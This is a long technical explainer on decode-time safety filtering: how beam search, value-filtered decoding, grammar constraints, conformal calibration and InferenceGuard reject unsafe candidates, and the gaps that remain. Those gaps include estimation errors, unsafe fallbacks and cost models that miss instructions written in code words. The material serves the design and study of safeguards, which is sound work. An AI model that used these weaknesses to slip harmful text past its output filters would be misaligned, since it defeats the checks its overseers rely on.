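# Rejecting unsafe candidates during beam search and other language model decoding

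## How beam search works and where a validator can reject candidates

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, uses those probabilities to build the text. Because this algorithm is separate, developers can change it without retraining the model. One such change adds a validator, which checks partial texts during decoding and removes those that break a safety rule, such as a ban on insults, long copied passages or dangerous commands. Decoding then continues from the remaining partial texts, so a user may still get a complete answer where a filter applied only to the finished text would have returned a refusal.

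Beam search is well suited to rejecting unsafe candidates because it keeps several partial texts at once, so when the validator removes one, the search can continue with the others. How well this works depends on details of the search, including how the decoder scores a partial text.

### Next-token probabilities and the beam

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, given the prompt. Products of hundreds of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to handle accurately, so decoders add logarithms instead:

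score(y₁ … y_T) = log P(y₁ | prompt) + log P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, so the score falls or stays the same as the text grows. The most probable text has the score closest to zero.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which are usually adjusted first. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling (also called top-p) draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.95.

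Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is either a, with probability 0.6, or b, with probability 0.4. Two tokens can follow a, each with probability 0.5, and one token follows b with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks a because it is more probable, and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although a text beginning with b has probability 0.36. Checking every possible text would avoid this mistake, but the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so any prompt has more than a billion two-token continuations.

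*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) traces beam search to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 work on speech recognition and describes each step as three operations. The decoder computes next-token probabilities for each partial text in the beam, extends each text by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the K candidates with the highest scores. K is the beam width, and K = 1 gives greedy decoding. Each partial text needs its own pass through the model, so a beam of 20 takes roughly as much computation as sampling 20 texts.

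A small example with K = 2 shows what rejection does. The first token is again a (0.6) or b (0.4), but now x (0.7) or y (0.3) follows either one.

| Candidate | Probability | Score (natural log) | Plain beam search | ax rejected, with refilling | ax rejected, no refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | −0.87 | kept | rejected | rejected |
| bx | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | −1.27 | kept | kept | kept |
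| ay | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | −1.71 | pruned | kept | pruned |
| by | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | −2.12 | pruned | pruned | pruned |

If the decoder refills the beam, it adds the next-best candidate, ay, and the beam still holds two candidates. Otherwise, only bx remains. A greedy decoder would do worse in either case because it drops b at the first step. After the validator rejects ax, the greedy decoder can choose only ay (0.18), not bx (0.28).

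### The rejection loop

The general procedure looks like this:

```
beam ← [prompt]
repeat until every text in beam has ended or reached the length limit:
    pool ← finished texts in beam, plus every one-token
           extension of the others, best score first       # extend
    kept ← []
    while kept has fewer than K texts and tries remain:    # refill
        c ← take the best candidate out of pool
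        if no check is due, or the validator accepts c:    # validate
            add c to kept
        else:
            record c as rejected
    if kept is empty:
        if rollbacks remain:
            restore an earlier beam; bar the rejected paths  # roll back
        else:
            output the fallback and stop                     # fall back
    else:
        beam ← kept                                          # prune
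output the best-scoring text in beam
```

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a decoder that keeps trying can nearly always find one that the validator will accept. But each successive candidate is less probable, and improbable tokens tend to make the text incoherent. A lower limit on tries reduces this risk but produces more refusals.

*A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLMSafeGuard, a version of beam search with a validator that compares candidates with stored examples of forbidden text. LLMSafeGuard generates new candidates until 2K are valid, skipping those it has already rejected. If every candidate at a step fails, it returns to the step of the previous check.

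Backtracking helps only if something changes on the second attempt, because beam search is deterministic and will produce the same rejected candidates from the same beam. The decoder must keep a record of the rejected paths so it can avoid them, or check more often the second time. After a set number of failures, it needs a fallback, which may be a fixed refusal, an empty output or the text up to the last accepted step.

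### From translation to database queries

Steering a beam with outside rules took hold in machine translation, where the aim was to force certain words in rather than reject them. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) describes a way to make a translator's corrections or a client's approved terminology appear in the output without changing the model. An ordinary beam would prune the required words whenever they scored badly, so grid beam search keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens already placed. At each step, the search can extend a partial text freely, start a required phrase or continue one. Only texts that contain every required token can be chosen as the final output. The running time grows with the number of required tokens.

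In a simulated English-to-German editing session, three rounds of corrections of up to three words each raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 18.44 to 43.92. Part of that gain was guaranteed because Hokamp and Liu took the corrections from the reference itself. Their terminology test is better evidence because they extracted its word lists automatically from separate training data. In that test, BLEU rose by about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese. Post and Vilar (2018) later fitted the same constraint tracking into one beam of fixed size in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*.

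*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) later showed a weakness directly relevant to safety filtering, which is that grid beam search places common words early and leaves rare ones until last. The search ranks partial texts by the probability of the words they already contain, so a text that already includes a hard-to-place word loses to one that has postponed it. In 1,000 generations with five random required words, the correlation between a word's frequency and its position was small but clear, at −0.10. With a larger model and more natural word sets, it reached −0.28. An older method, which keeps a separate beam for every subset of requirements, showed no significant bias but took about 47 seconds per text, compared with 21 for grid beam search. Papay and Klinger's remedy is to lower each partial text's score by an estimate of how hard the remaining words will be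 to place, which finds more probable texts in almost the same time.

A safety validator likewise does not account for how a partial text will continue. A partial text heading for a violation keeps its high score until the violation appears, so it can push safer but less probable texts out of the beam before the validator rejects it. The counterpart of Papay and Klinger's estimate would be the value function, the probability that a partial text ends safely if the unfiltered model continues it.

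*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) introduced outright rejection. It used T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google, to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The models often wrote queries that no database could run, so PICARD adds a parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, to beam search. At each step, it checks the few most probable next tokens of each partial query and gives the invalid ones a score of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

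The parser can do this because it accepts input in pieces. According to the documentation of Scholak and colleagues' code, it returns a function that can resume parsing at the next token for each valid fragment, and a failure for each invalid one. Its strictest setting also partly checks meaning. If a query selects a column, some table in the query must contain that column, and the parser enforces this as soon as it has read the list of tables. For one test question, the model generated a query selecting "maker" and "model" from a table that did not contain both, and only this setting caught the error.

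On the development set of Spider, a collection of such questions, 12% of the largest model's queries caused an execution error. With PICARD, 2% were unusable, all because the search ended without a valid query. The share of queries that matched the reference rose from 71.5% to 75.5%, and the average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Accuracy with the parser increased as the beam widened from one to two and levelled off above four, but a wider beam did not help these models without the parser. This suggests that the extra candidates helped only when something was removing the bad ones.

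*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) extended the approach to other formal grammars and to greedy decoding and sampling. It also noted that whoever runs the filter needs the model's next-token probabilities, which hosted services such as OpenAI's did not supply in full at the time. PICARD's success also depends on SQL's exact grammar, which lets a parser tell for certain when a fragment is already invalid. Safety rules seldom allow this certainty.

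### Design choices

A decoder can check candidates before or after it prunes. Checking after pruning takes at most K validator calls per step, but each rejection leaves the beam one candidate short, and if all the candidates share a bad opening, the beam can empty in one step. Checking before pruning keeps the beam full but can take far more calls. With K = 4 and Llama 1's 32,000-token vocabulary, there would be 128,000 candidates at every step. In its main runs, PICARD checks only the two most probable tokens for each partial query, which takes eight calls per step when K = 4. Scholak and colleagues found that checking more tokens per query had a modest to negligible effect. The loop above instead tests candidates in order of score and stops after K acceptances, so it makes K calls plus one for each rejection.

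Checking after every token catches a violation as early as possible, but the validator must evaluate unfinished sentences and even unfinished words. Waiting for a block, such as a clause or sentence, gives the validator more context, but more text must be discarded if the check fails. LLMSafeGuard (Dong et al.) varies the interval, checking often while the candidates resemble its forbidden examples and less often when they do not.

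In the SQL experiments by Scholak and colleagues, accuracy improved when the parser checked queries only as they were about to end, but it improved much more when the parser checked them at every step. The gap began to close only with large beams. Earlier systems that filtered finished queries had needed beams of 16 to 100.

A validator can safely reject a candidate early if later tokens can't undo the violation. Cooper and colleagues use beam search to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a memorised passage with a few changes. Suppose the limit is five differing tokens, counted position by position. Once a candidate has six, later tokens can't reduce the count, so removing it doesn't discard any valid results. Variants of the search that prune such candidates often gave better estimates in less time. Checks for offensive language lack this guarantee, because a sentence that opens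 with a slur may go on to condemn it.

The developer must also decide what counts as a failure. An absolute threshold rejects every candidate whose estimated harm exceeds a fixed value, so it may remove none or all of them. The alternative is to reject a fixed share, such as the worst quarter. Given four candidates with harm estimates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, this rule rejects the last one even though all four are harmless. If the estimates are 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, it keeps three dangerous candidates. Rejecting a fixed share always leaves candidates for the search to continue with, but only an absolute threshold ensures that no candidate above the limit passes a check, and no single rule can guarantee both.

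### Reweighting and blocking

Many safety methods that act during decoding never reject anything. They multiply each next-token probability by an estimate of how likely the continuation is to satisfy the rule:

P(token | text, rule) ∝ P(token | text) × P(rule | text, token)

Dong and colleagues place GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and CriticControl in this family. The four systems differ mainly in how they train the model that supplies the second factor.

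In the K = 2 example, suppose that this factor is 0.5 for ax and 0.9 for the other candidates. Then ax falls from 0.42 to 0.21 and bx from 0.28 to 0.25, while ay drops to 0.16. The suspect text loses first place but stays in the beam, and it can regain the lead if its next tokens are probable enough. A factor of zero would have removed ax, so rejection is the extreme case of reweighting, where every factor is one or zero. Softer reweighting tolerates a validator's mistakes better, but it cannot guarantee that a forbidden text is never output.

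Blocking happens after the answer is finished, when a classifier checks the whole text and either releases it or replaces it with a refusal. The classifier has the full context, which a validator inside the decoding loop lacks. But by then the model has used all its computation on one answer, and there is no partial text left to continue from. A system can combine the two methods by filtering candidates during the search and then checking the final answer.

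### Repetition and the meaning of perplexity

Beam search often produces repetitive text, and any safety filter built on it inherits this problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's 762-million-parameter GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced repetitive continuations 73.66% of the time and beam search with a beam width of 16 did 28.94% of the time, compared with 0.36% for nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 and 0.28% for human text. Wider beams produced less repetition, largely because their texts were shorter.

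Holtzman and colleagues found that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each occurrence made the next one more probable. A search for high-probability text will therefore keep repeating a phrase once it has started to loop. Human writing regularly includes less predictable words, perhaps because, as Holtzman and colleagues conjecture, speakers avoid stating the obvious. Repetition is worst in open-ended writing. In translation, the source text constrains what should come next, which is why beam search worked well there.

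Some newer models still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models but a good deal in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to imperfect learning. Others point to repetition in the training text, and *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the data or the trained weights explain repetition.

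It is clearer why models fail to leave a loop. Chen and Wang (2026) proved in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escape. Greedy decoding cannot escape while the looping token remains the most probable, and nucleus sampling cannot escape at a step where that token's probability reaches the threshold. In tests on eleven open models with a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were locked in this sense. A validator can make escape less likely by rejecting the tokens that lead out of a loop, which raises the looping token's share of the remaining probability. It can also help if it treats the repeated phrase itself as a violation.

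Beam search is less prone to loops than greedy decoding, as the GPT-2 figures show. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) argues that beam search with a width of two or more and early stopping can escape a loop by keeping a non-repetitive candidate in the beam. This depends on the repetitive continuation not being too far ahead in probability, but Chen and Wang's measurements suggest that it often is too far ahead after many repetitions.

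These loops distort the usual measure of text quality. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × score)

where n is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; at 0.99 it is about 1.01. Researchers often read low values as fluency, but the formula measures only predictability, and nothing is more predictable than the twentieth repetition of a phrase. In the GPT-2 experiment beam search had a perplexity of 1.48 and human text 12.38. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a good decoder should come close to the human value rather than go as low as possible.

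The same distortion occurs with current models. In a comparison of steered texts, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the lowest perplexities for a string of repetitions and a very simple sentence, and the highest for a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place. A validator that breaks a model out of a repetitive loop will therefore tend to raise perplexity while improving the text. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes a partial remedy, already common in work on diffusion language models, of reporting unigram entropy alongside perplexity. Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text uses different tokens, and it drops sharply when the text repeats itself.

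## What theory says rejection does to the output

When a decoder rejects a candidate, the remaining candidates share its probability. Rejection therefore removes unsafe texts and also changes how often each safe text appears. The size of this change depends on how early the validator acts.

Suppose a model receives a dangerous request. Its first token is either a, the start of a compliant answer, with probability 0.9, or b, the start of a refusal, with probability 0.1. Texts that begin with b are always safe. After a, the model writes either an unsafe token u, with probability 0.99, or a harmless token s, with probability 0.01, and this second token determines whether the text is safe. The unfiltered model therefore produces a safe text 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 10.9% of the time.

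One reasonable aim is to condition on safety, which means keeping the model's own distribution but restricting it to safe texts. The safe texts that begin with *a* have a total probability of 0.009, and those that begin with *b* have 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.109, gives a probability of 8.3% for *a* and 91.7% for *b*.

A validator that recognises a violation only when it appears accepts a, so 90% of texts still begin that way. It then rejects u, which makes s certain, although the model gave it a probability of only 1%. Every text is safe, but most start as compliant answers and then have a very unlikely continuation.

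The value function V gives the chance of a safe ending without a filter, which is 0.01 for a and 1 for b. A filter that requires a value of at least 0.5 rejects a immediately, leaving only b. Reweighting each token by exp(2V) instead multiplies a's probability by 1.02 and b's by 7.39. After rescaling, a still has a probability of 55%.

| Method | Texts beginning with a | Safe texts | KL divergence from the unfiltered model |
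|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 10.9% | 0 |
| Conditioning on safety | 8.3% | 100% | 2.22 |
| Rejection when the violation appears | 90% | 100% | 4.14 |
| Value filter, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |
| Reweighting by exp(2V) at both steps | 55% | 48% | 0.44 |

The last column shows how far each method departs from the unfiltered model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the texts the new decoder generates. Conditioning has the lowest divergence possible for a decoder that generates only safe texts. The value filter's divergence is close to that, while late rejection's is almost twice as large. Reweighting has the lowest divergence of all, but about half of its texts are unsafe.

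### Grammar-aligned decoding

Much of the theory comes from work on grammars, where decoders mask forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that masking can distort the model's distribution and produce outputs that are grammatical but improbable, and therefore poor. They defined grammar-aligned decoding as sampling from the model's own distribution restricted to grammatical texts.

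*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with a model that gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Under conditioning, each would have probability 1/17. A masking decoder chooses 0 as the first digit half the time, and after that the grammar allows only 00000. That string therefore gets probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 gets 1/32.

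As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, exact conditioning requires weighting each next token by the probability that the model will go on to complete the text successfully:

P(token | text, safe ending) = P(token | text) × V(text + token) / V(text)

This is the reweighting formula used by systems such as FUDGE and GeDi, with an exact value function in place of a trained classifier. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels the intermediate values. The product is the text's original probability divided by the prompt's value if the text is safe, and zero if it is unsafe. Reweighting can therefore rule out every unsafe text, but only if its factor falls to exactly zero when a violation becomes certain.

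For a grammar, V is what Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines this as the probability that a sampled continuation ends in a valid text. A parser shows whether this probability is above zero, but not how large it is. In the example, a parser-like validator would accept both a and b, although their chances of ending safely differ by a factor of 100.

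Park and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), learns these probabilities from the invalid continuations it samples. It starts by assuming that every unexplored continuation is valid, so in the example both first tokens have an estimated value of 1. If the first text begins with a, the algorithm finds that u is invalid and subtracts u's 99% probability, lowering the estimate for a to 0.01. The next text then has the correct 8.3% chance of beginning with a.

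One text is enough here because a single token accounts for all the unsafe probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can subtract an error only after encountering it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. This is a serious problem for safety, since a model can phrase the same dangerous instruction in many ways.

ASAp matches the conditional distribution only in the limit of many samples. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes the remaining distortion to ASAp's use of masking to generate each text. Its own algorithm uses rejection sampling, which draws texts from the model and discards invalid ones, and it prunes openings already known to be invalid. Every accepted text is therefore an exact sample from the conditional distribution.

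Simple rejection sampling needs no value function, only a validator for finished texts. In the example it takes about nine attempts on average to get a safe text. That average falls to 1.2 if the model is safe 86% of the time and rises to a thousand if it is safe 0.1% of the time, so the method takes the most computation on the prompts where filtering matters most.

The same comparison applies to rollback. A sampling decoder that restarts from the prompt after every violation is performing rejection sampling. If it goes back only one token, it keeps the opening that led to the violation and distorts the output in the same way as masking. Longer rollbacks give the decoder more chances to choose a different opening, but they discard more text.

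Sequential Monte Carlo applies a similar correction while sampling several partial texts in parallel, much as beam search keeps several candidates. It weights each text by the share of next-token probability that passed the check, then resamples the texts according to those weights. After the second token, texts beginning with a have a weight of 0.01 and those beginning with b have a weight of 1. With enough texts, resampling reduces the share beginning with a to about 8.3%.

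Developers can also train the model to work within the constraint. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, and it improved masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. On two of the tasks, it matched or outperformed sampling methods, including sequential Monte Carlo, that generated ten times as much text. However, developers must retrain the model, which decoding filters are meant to let them avoid.

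### Filtering on the value function

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the value function to decide which tokens to reject. Their decoder samples only from tokens whose value is at least a threshold c:

P_c(token | text) = P(token | text) / Z if V(text + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, so dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to one. Permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, so if one was twice as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterward.

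Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other next-token distribution that excludes the same tokens is closer to the model in KL divergence. For any distribution q that uses only permitted tokens, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q ‖ P) = KL(q ‖ P_c) + log(1/Z)

The second part is the same for every choice of q. The first part is zero only when q equals P_c, so only P_c minimizes the divergence. In the example Z is 0.1, which gives the divergence of 2.30 in the table. Conditioning is slightly closer to the model because it keeps the few safe texts that begin with a, which this filter excludes.

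They also prove that filtering cannot lower expected safety. The value of a partial text is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the current value is at least c, every rejected token is below average, so removing them can only raise the average. If the current value is below c, every permitted token has a higher value than the current text. The proof starts from finished texts, whose safety the filter does not affect, and applies this argument one step at a time back to the prompt.

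From this, Einbinder and colleagues conclude that a filtered text always has a probability of at least c of ending safely. If the value function is exact, their definitions imply the stronger result that any threshold above zero rejects every final token that would complete an unsafe text, because a finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not.

The decoder also cannot run out of permitted tokens later. If a partial text has a value of at least c, at least one next token must also have a value of at least c, because an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. Once the decoder finds a permitted first token, it can continue until the text ends, and that text will be safe. This holds whether the threshold is 0.05 or 0.8. A higher threshold makes the filter intervene earlier but does not make the finished texts any safer.

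An unsafe output must therefore come from an error in the estimated values or from the fallback, which uses the candidate with the highest estimated value when none passes. The fallback is necessary when no first token reaches the threshold. The published algorithm draws a fixed number of candidates from the model and accepts the first that passes, so it can also use the fallback when a permitted token exists but is not drawn.

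In the example, there is a 35% chance that all ten draws produce a. Even with perfect values, the fallback would then choose a, and the text would probably end unsafely. Reducing the chance of missing b to below 1% takes 44 draws. A decoder that checked the whole vocabulary would always find b but would have to evaluate far more candidates.

The exponential reweighting in the table has a weaker guarantee because it constrains only the average value of the next token. Einbinder and colleagues show that, with a suitable strength at each step, it is the smallest change to the model that keeps this average at or above c, whereas their filter requires every token to meet that level. With c = 0.5, the average rule still lets the decoder choose token a slightly more than half the time at the first step. If the rule holds at every step, at least half of the finished texts are safe, while an exact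 filter makes all of them safe.

### The limit on false rejections

A filter can also interrupt texts that would have ended safely. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts and 86 of the answers are safe, about the rate for the unfiltered model in one of Einbinder and colleagues' experiments. When an answer's value first falls below 0.5, the answer is more likely to end unsafely than safely. On average, then, the answers that fall below 0.5 at some point include at least as many unsafe ones as safe ones. Only 14 answers are unsafe, so the filter can interrupt at most 14 of the 86 safe ones, or 16%.

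With a threshold of 0.8, an answer that has just fallen below it can still have nearly an 80% chance of ending safely. Up to four safe answers can fall below the threshold for every unsafe one, so the limit rises to 56 out of 86, or 65%. In general:

share of safe texts interrupted ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of the model's texts that are safe. The counting argument applies to a mixture of prompts as well as to a single one.

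Einbinder and colleagues reach the same bound by a more formal route. At each step, they compare how likely the text so far would be among unsafe texts with how likely it would be among safe ones. Among texts that end safely, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching a level L. A value below c corresponds to a ratio above

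L = (1 − c) / c × p / (1 − p)

and 1/L is the bound given above.

The bound is informative only when the threshold is below p. In the opening example, where p is 0.109, a threshold of 0.5 gives a meaningless limit of more than 800%. The true rate of false rejection is 8.3%, the share of safe texts that begin with *a*. The bound is loose here because it allows for texts that fall just below the threshold, whereas *a* falls to 0.01.

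A low threshold therefore looks ideal in theory, because with exact values it interrupts fewer safe texts and still blocks every unsafe one. Real filters need a higher threshold because their estimates may miss a violation at the end, and a higher threshold adds chances to stop the text earlier.

### Errors in the estimated values

Calculating the value function exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all safe continuations, which is impossible for texts of ordinary length. A decoder could estimate it by sampling continuations, but 100 samples would still leave a standard error of up to five percentage points, and the decoder would have to sample again for every candidate. Einbinder and colleagues instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

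A filter can still reject every unsafe text when its estimates have small errors. Suppose every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value and the threshold is 0.5. A finished unsafe text has a true value of 0, so its estimate is at most 0.1 and the filter rejects it. However, the decoder may still get stuck, because a partial text with an estimate of 0.5 could have a true value of 0.4. All its next tokens could then fall below the threshold, which would force the decoder to use its fallback. Larger errors can let an unsafe text pass, and a trained classifier has no guaranteed limit on the size of its errors.

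A hard threshold ignores errors that leave a token on the same side of it. Reweighting is affected by every error because it puts the estimate in an exponent. Einbinder and colleagues measure the effect by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same set of tokens. If estimates can be wrong by up to η, reweighting by exp(λV) can shift by as much as

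tanh(λη / 2)

With η = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points for λ = 2 and 46 for λ = 10. A hard filter does not change if no token's true value is within 0.1 of the threshold.

Near the threshold, the filter is more sensitive to estimation errors than mild reweighting is. If a's true value were 0.45 instead of 0.01, overestimating it by 0.05 would make the filter accept a, raising the probability of choosing it from 0 to 90%. The same error would barely affect mild reweighting.

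Einbinder and colleagues also compared the two methods in simulations with a 50-token vocabulary, using errors that pushed every value towards the threshold. The filter still chose tokens whose true value was, on average, 0.04 to 0.24 higher. Its advantage was smallest when most of the probability lay near the threshold. The simulations cover one step at a time, so they do not show how errors accumulate over a long answer.

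### Conformal calibration

The bound from Ville's inequality no longer holds once estimates replace the true values. Einbinder and colleagues restore control of false rejections with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples:

1. Collect answers that the unfiltered model wrote and that a judge labelled safe.
2. Run the value estimator over each answer and record the lowest value it reaches.
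3. Choose the highest threshold that would have interrupted no more than a small share of these answers.

With 999 safe answers and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-lowest recorded minimum. If a new safe answer comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 50 places, which happens 5% of the time.

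The argument holds regardless of how good the estimator is. An estimator that produced random numbers would also interrupt only 5% of safe answers, but it would miss about 95% of unsafe ones. A better estimator allows a higher threshold at the same false rejection rate and so catches more violations, but calibration does not limit how many it misses.

Calibrating the filter on unsafe answers could show how often it detects a problem at some point in an answer. This would not measure the safety of the final output, because the first rejection changes the text that follows, and the new continuation may also be unsafe.

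The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For example, a threshold calibrated on ordinary questions may interrupt far more than 5% of safe answers to medical questions. An answer counts as safe if the judge labels it safe, and the judge in the experiments was a language model.

### The theorem behind InferenceGuard

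In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a decoder called InferenceGuard. They prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal version of it produces safe responses "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

They treat decoding as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. A task cost measures how unhelpful the finished answer is, and a separate model assigns a safety cost to each step. They aim to minimise the task cost while keeping the total safety cost within a budget.

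The central step is to add the remaining safety budget to the state. If the budget is 10 and the first three steps have safety costs of 4, 3 and 5, the remaining budget falls to 6, then 3, then −2. (The full version also discounts later costs.) Once the budget runs out, the task cost becomes infinite, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary minimisation problem.

In the proof, any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability 1. Texts within the budget cost the same as before, so the policy that minimises the new cost is also the best one that satisfies the original constraint.

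Software replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal costs converge to those of the infinite version as the penalty grows. In ordinary decoding, a finite penalty can be enough, because choosing a token completely determines the next state and each finished text therefore has a fixed cost. Without discounting, a penalty larger than the highest task cost makes every text that exceeds the budget worse than every text that stays within it.

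Under the theorem, the output will be within the budget if a text within the budget exists and the search finds the best text. The theorem assumes that safety costs are never negative, so later tokens cannot restore budget already used. It does not provide a way to find the best text.

InferenceGuard uses a form of beam search that samples and scores blocks of tokens. When safety costs are available only for complete answers, it uses a trained critic, a small network that predicts whether the finished text will stay within the budget. If no block passes, it samples again, avoiding tokens that have already failed at the same positions. In the last allowed round, it keeps its candidates even if none of them is safe.

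Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule does not determine how many samples the search needs. If safe blocks have a combined probability of 1%, a round of 128 samples misses them all 28% of the time, and a round of 512 misses them all 0.6% of the time. The theorem does not cover these failures or the critic's mistakes. In Ji and colleagues' tests, about 9% of the answers from a model without safety training exceeded the budget.

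The tracker cannot replace the critic, because it records a cost only after the cost has occurred. Ji and colleagues found it ineffective in methods that choose one token at a time, because it has no influence while budget remains, and the decoder cannot recover once the budget is used up. Rejecting u after accepting a has the same weakness. A filter needs either a prediction of how the text will continue or alternative candidates to return to.

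Even a perfect search would be safe only according to its cost model. If that model assigns no cost to dangerous instructions written in code words, a text containing them stays within the budget. The search may even favour such texts, because it selects the most helpful answer within the budget. More generally, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to preventing harmful content with filters that cannot access a model's internals.

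### What carries over to beam search

A guarantee about which texts a decoder can produce holds however the decoder chooses among them. For example, if a validator always rejects forbidden tokens, they cannot appear in the output of sampling, greedy decoding or beam search. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that such a guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, not the probabilities the model assigns, and does not ensure that a generated program is complete or correct.

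If the value function is exact, every partial text in the beam with a value of at least c still has at least one permitted next token, so the beam need never become empty after the first step. But the decoder may have to look well beyond the most probable extensions to find that token. If the number of tries were limited, the decoder would need the fallback again.

Results about closeness to the model's distribution apply to sampling. Beam search returns the same text every time, so it has no distribution of outputs to compare with the model's. It can instead be judged by whether it finds the most probable safe text. Conditioning on safety divides the probability of every safe text by the same number, so the ranking of safe texts stays the same. An exhaustive search that rejected violations only as they appeared would therefore find the most probable safe text, as long as it used the model's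 original probabilities.

Rescaling the remaining probabilities after each rejection can change which text beam search returns. In the example, suppose *b* has only one continuation, so its text has probability 0.1, while the safe text *as* has probability 0.009. With a beam width of 2 and the original probabilities, *b* wins. If the decoder rescales after rejecting *u*, *s* gets a probability of 1, so *as* scores 0.9 and beats *b*. Sampling needs this rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, but beam search does not.

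Even with the original probabilities, a real beam can lose b if the violation appears one token later. If a has two equally likely continuations before the violation, each scores 0.45, and together they push b out of a beam of width 2. A value filter would avoid this by rejecting a at the first step.

The value function measures safety under sampling, so it can mislead beam search. Suppose that a partial text has one unsafe next token with probability 0.1 and 90 safe ones with probability 0.01 each. Its value is 0.9, but beam search ranks the unsafe token first because it is the most probable. An exact filter that checks every token would reject the unsafe token. A decoder that checks less often could accept the partial text because of its high value and then add the unsafe token.

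For the same reason, the 16% and 65% limits on false rejections do not apply directly to beam search. They are averages over texts sampled from the model, and the text that beam search would otherwise return may be one the filter would interrupt.

Conformal calibration is easier to adapt. Developers would need to collect safe answers produced by unfiltered beam search and, for each one, record the lowest estimated value among all the candidates the beam kept, not just along the winning text. A filter that removes none of those candidates cannot change the result. But a wider beam keeps more candidates, and their lowest value will usually be below the lowest value along the winning text. Keeping the same limit on false rejections would then require a lower threshold, so the filter would miss more violations.

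## Experiments with a similarity check inside beam search

A similarity check needs only examples of forbidden text, whereas estimating a value function takes training data and a classifier. The decoder rejects any candidate that resembles one of these examples too closely. Dong and colleagues built LLMSafeGuard around such a check so that developers could add a safety rule without training anything. They tested it on toxic language and on passages copied from books.

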